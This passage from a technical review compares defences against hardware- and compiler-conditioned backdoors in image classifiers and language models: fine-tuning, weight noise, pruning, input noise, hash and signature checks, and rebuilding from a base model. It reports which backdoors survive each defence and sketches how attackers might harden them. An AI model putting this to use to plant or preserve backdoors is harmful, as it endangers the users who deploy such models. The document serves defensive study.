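Wang and colleagues report in their abstract that three defences cut the attack success rate to at most 2%. In their detailed results, only fine-tuning does so, while higher precision and input noise leave much of the backdoor working.

The fine-tuning updated the model's later layers on a small, trusted dataset with correct answers. It lowered the average success rate of the backdoor version that uses the Inductor compiler from 85.0% to 0.6%. The backdoor's success rate, averaged over the four tasks, was at most 2% for every model, and accuracy on clean inputs averaged 100%.

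The other two versions were harder to remove. With CUDA Graphs, the attacker's answer still appeared on up to 12.8% of inputs with the trigger, depending on the model. With 8-bit quantization, the average over the seven models fell from about 95% to 24%, but two models still gave the attacker's answer about half the time. Before quantization, both of these fine-tuned models answered every input with the trigger correctly, so an auditor who tested them only in that state would have missed the backdoor even if they had the trigger.

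Quantization may protect the backdoor by cancelling small updates. If fine-tuning doesn't move a weight far enough to reach the next 8-bit value, the quantized weight stays the same. Wang and colleagues say this effect makes training harder for the attacker, and it could hinder a defender in the same way.

Chen and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they fine-tuned three classifiers containing DcL-BD. Some of the remaining success is chance, because even a clean model gives the attacker's label to images that really belong to that class. If a clean model gives the label at a rate b and the fine-tuned model at a rate a, the trigger still redirects roughly

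(a − b) / (1 − b)

of the images. The last column of the table gives this estimate.

| Classifier | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Clean model | Images the trigger still redirects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet, 10 classes | 100.00% | 24.43% | 9.95% | 16% |
| VGG16, 10 classes | 100.00% | 18.39% | 9.95% | 9% |
| ResNet-18, 100 classes | 99.99% | 4.78% | 1.10% | 4% |

Fine-tuning made the attack much less reliable, but an attacker who can try several images would still succeed before long. Chen and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning alone is not a sufficient defence. After fine-tuning, they also still found between 88 and 126 natural triggers per model, which are pixel patterns that nobody planted but that change the model's label after compilation. This is expected because fine-tuning changes where a classifier's near-ties occur but can't eliminate them.

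### Why the results differ

Nobody has run the same fine-tuning on all of these attacks, so any explanation is conjecture. Chen and colleagues don't report their learning rate, number of steps or amount of data, and they may have trained too little.

The backdoor's design probably matters too. A backdoor that relies on a planted near-tie has no other mechanism once the gap changes. In DcL-BD, the later layers learned to turn the trigger's strong signal into the attacker's label. Clean images rarely produce that signal, so fine-tuning on them may leave the learned response largely intact, as with a conventional backdoor.

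Wang and colleagues knew that their backdoor's harmful response was in the later layers and retrained those layers, but a real defender might not know where the response is.

It is also unclear whether the surviving DcL-BD backdoors still depend on the compiler, because Chen and colleagues report one success rate for each fine-tuned model, not separate rates before and after compilation. If the trigger now works in the uncompiled model too, an ordinary backdoor scanner might find it.

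Loose and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning against FloatDoor. Its platform signal starts in the early layers, so retraining only the later layers would leave it in place. Updating every layer therefore looks safer for a defender who doesn't know what kind of backdoor to expect.

### Adding noise to the weights or pruning them

Loose and colleagues tested two less demanding ways of changing FloatDoor's weights. They used the version that writes one invisible character on an H200 and a different one on an H100, and ran 200 prompts on each.

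The first method adds a small random number to every weight. The second, pruning, sets the least important weights to zero. Magnitude pruning selects the smallest weights in each row of a matrix, while Wanda, an existing pruning method, selects weights based on both their size and how active their inputs are on 128 sample prompts. The table shows how often both platforms still produced their assigned characters, and how much the model's scores on two general benchmarks changed, in percentage points.

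| Change to the weights | Both characters correct | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | – | – |
| Noise with standard deviation 0.00001 | 39% (± 46) | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Noise, 0.0001 | 38% (± 34) | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Noise, 0.0003 | 65% (± 26) | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Noise, 0.001 | 11% (± 16) | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Noise, 0.003 | 1% (± 2) | −4.4 | −4.2 |
| Noise, 0.01 | 0% | −42.4 | −40.0 |
| Magnitude pruning, 10% of weights | 0% | 0.0 | +0.4 |
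| Magnitude pruning, 30% | 0.5% | −4.1 | −2.3 |
| Magnitude pruning, 50% | 0.5% | −41.0 | −31.7 |
| Wanda pruning, 10% | 0% | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Wanda pruning, 30% | 0% | −1.9 | −1.4 |
| Wanda pruning, 50% | 0% | −9.2 | −9.6 |

Adding noise to the weights does not reliably remove the backdoor. Each noise result is an average over three random draws, and the large spread shows that their effects differed greatly. At the lowest level, a mean of 39% and a standard deviation of 46 are possible only if one noisy copy kept the backdoor working on about 90% of prompts while the other two mostly lost it. More noise was not always more effective, since the backdoor survived better at 0.0003 than at 0.0001. Noise at 0.003 removed it almost completely, but by then the model had lost more than four points on both benchmarks.

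Even the lowest noise level, 0.00001, had an effect, which is surprising. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so if the noisy weights were stored in that format, noise this small would usually have been rounded away. Changing only some of the smallest weights may have been enough to disturb the rounding in the early layers.

Pruning 10% of the weights gave the best result, because it broke the backdoor and barely lowered the benchmark scores. Each pruning result comes from a single run, but the backdoor worked on at most 0.5% of prompts in all four runs at 10% and 30%, so luck is an unlikely explanation, at least for this model and pair of GPUs.

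As with the float32 test, a score of zero doesn't prove that the characters disappeared. Loose and colleagues didn't prune the model that writes insecure code, so a defender who prunes such a model should test its code again in case the insecure version now appears on every platform.

Fine-tuning and pruning can activate other backdoors. Loose and colleagues cite an attack that stays dormant until the user fine-tunes the model, and Wang and colleagues cite one that pruning activates. After any such change, the defender needs to test the new model as carefully as the old one.

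Changing the weights also can't remove a backdoor that is partly in the chip, as in the attack by Amgain and colleagues. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* reports that fine-tuning and pruning did not weaken an attack of this kind.

### Adding noise to the input

A service can also leave the weights unchanged and add noise to each input. The one-picture backdoors survive random noise only up to about 1,000 ULPs. For pixel values just below 1, one brightness step in an 8-bit image is more than 60 times that limit, and most classifiers could probably tolerate noise of that size. Möller and colleagues call input noise a simple defence, as long as it doesn't hurt the model's performance.

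The noisy picture is still close to a tie, so the noise may make both devices agree on the wrong label. If the service draws new noise for every request, an attacker can keep sending the picture until the wrong label comes out.

Wang and colleagues added noise to the input embeddings of language models, the lists of numbers that represent input tokens. With the Inductor version, the average success rate fell from 85.0% to 47.1%, but the effect varied widely between models. The rate fell from 92% to 25% on Llama-3.2-3B and only from 79% to 78% on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

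The noise also made the trigger work more often in eager mode, where the model gave the attacker's answer in about 38% of cases, up from 11%. The noise removed most of the difference between the two modes but left the model giving many wrong answers in both. With 8-bit quantization, the attack's success rate was still about 72% on average.

Some models also lost accuracy on clean inputs. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 100% to 83% with Inductor and to 36% with quantization, which is worse than guessing at random between two answers.

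### What the defender gives up

Published benchmark scores and safety tests apply to the original weights, so a defender who changes the weights has to repeat the important evaluations, preferably on the serving platform.

Fine-tuning also needs examples that the attacker hasn't tampered with, and for an image classifier those examples need correct labels. One step on 256 images takes little compute, but a longer run on a large language model can require many GPUs. Magnitude pruning needs no data, so it suits a team that has only the weights.

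The new file also won't match the publisher's hash or signature. Colleagues who receive it can't check it against the original release, so the team has to issue its own hash and record how it made the change.

None of these measures shows whether the original model had a backdoor. A team that prunes every download might disable an attack without noticing it, and so wouldn't know to warn other users or stop trusting the publisher. If the team keeps an untouched copy of the download, an investigator can at least run it on several platforms later.

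### Attackers who expect the weights to change

None of the backdoors in these results was designed to survive the defence, a gap that Loose and colleagues acknowledge for FloatDoor. No later study appears to have tested a hardware-conditioned backdoor built to withstand fine-tuning, pruning or weight noise.

An attacker who relies on near-ties can do little to adapt. They could keep only the versions of the model whose backdoor survives a few trial rounds of fine-tuning, but the defender will fine-tune on different images, which will change the gap between the near-tied scores by a different amount.

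An attacker probably has more scope to make FloatDoor withstand these changes, because its signal doesn't have to be as precise. In one noisy copy, the backdoor still worked on about 90% of prompts, though the attacker had done nothing to prepare for the noise. An attacker who added noise or pruning during training might be able to make the backdoor tolerate both.

The attacker could also use techniques from conventional backdoors, some of which persist after fine-tuning, as *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) notes. If the platform signal then failed, the model might still contain the harmful response. Defenders have no standard tool for finding it, since *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) reports that security researchers have not yet agreed on a practical, scalable defence against backdoors in language models.

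### What a hash or signature proves

A user can check whether the weights come from a trustworthy source instead of repairing suspect ones. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing even one bit of the file almost certainly changes the hash. A digital signature also shows who released the file, because only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature.

Hash and signature checks detect if an attacker has swapped the model file after its release. The user has to get the hash or the publisher's public key from a separate trusted source, because someone who can replace a model on a web page can probably also replace the hash listed next to it.

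The checks also have to cover every file that affects the model. *BadEngram* (2026) describes a backdoor in the memory tables that some language models read as they run. If a developer distributes these tables separately, an attacker can replace them without touching the main weights. The same applies to adapters, which are small files of weight changes that users load on top of a model. In Wang and colleagues' scenario, the attacker may release the backdoor as an adapter.

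Checking the weights' hash and signature doesn't reveal what the publisher put in them. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker is the publisher, in which case both checks pass.

| Who altered the weights | Does the check reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Someone who replaced the file after its release | Yes, if the hash or public key comes from a separate trusted source |
| Someone who tampered with the file before the publisher signed it | No |
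| The publisher | No |
| Someone who modified a well-known model and released it under their own name | It shows only that the weights differ from the original, as they do in any fine-tuned model |

### Rebuilding from a trusted base model

Many third-party models are modified versions of a well-known base model. A company that wants to use a stranger's coding model based on Qwen3-8B could instead download the original Qwen3-8B from its developer, verify the file, and fine-tune it on its own coding examples. The new model doesn't use the stranger's weights, so it can't inherit a backdoor from them. This is more dependable than fine-tuning the suspect weights, which disturbs a backdoor but may not remove it.

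The company needs suitable data and computing power, and its version may perform worse than the one it replaces. The company should also be careful about using the stranger's training data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* cites research in which nearly the same number of poisoned examples was enough to plant a conventional backdoor in large models as in small ones. Poisoned data is less likely to plant a hardware-conditioned backdoor, because in all four known attacks the attacker trains or edits the weights directly.

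Loose and colleagues regard a trusted supply chain as the only viable safeguard for users who can't accept inference that is slower or uses more memory, at least until defences against FloatDoor become standard. A user who rebuilds a model from its base must still trust the base model's developer, who could also have planted a backdoor. If the third party trained its model from scratch, there is no base model to rebuild from, and the user can only choose another model or change the weights without knowing whether they contained a backdoor.
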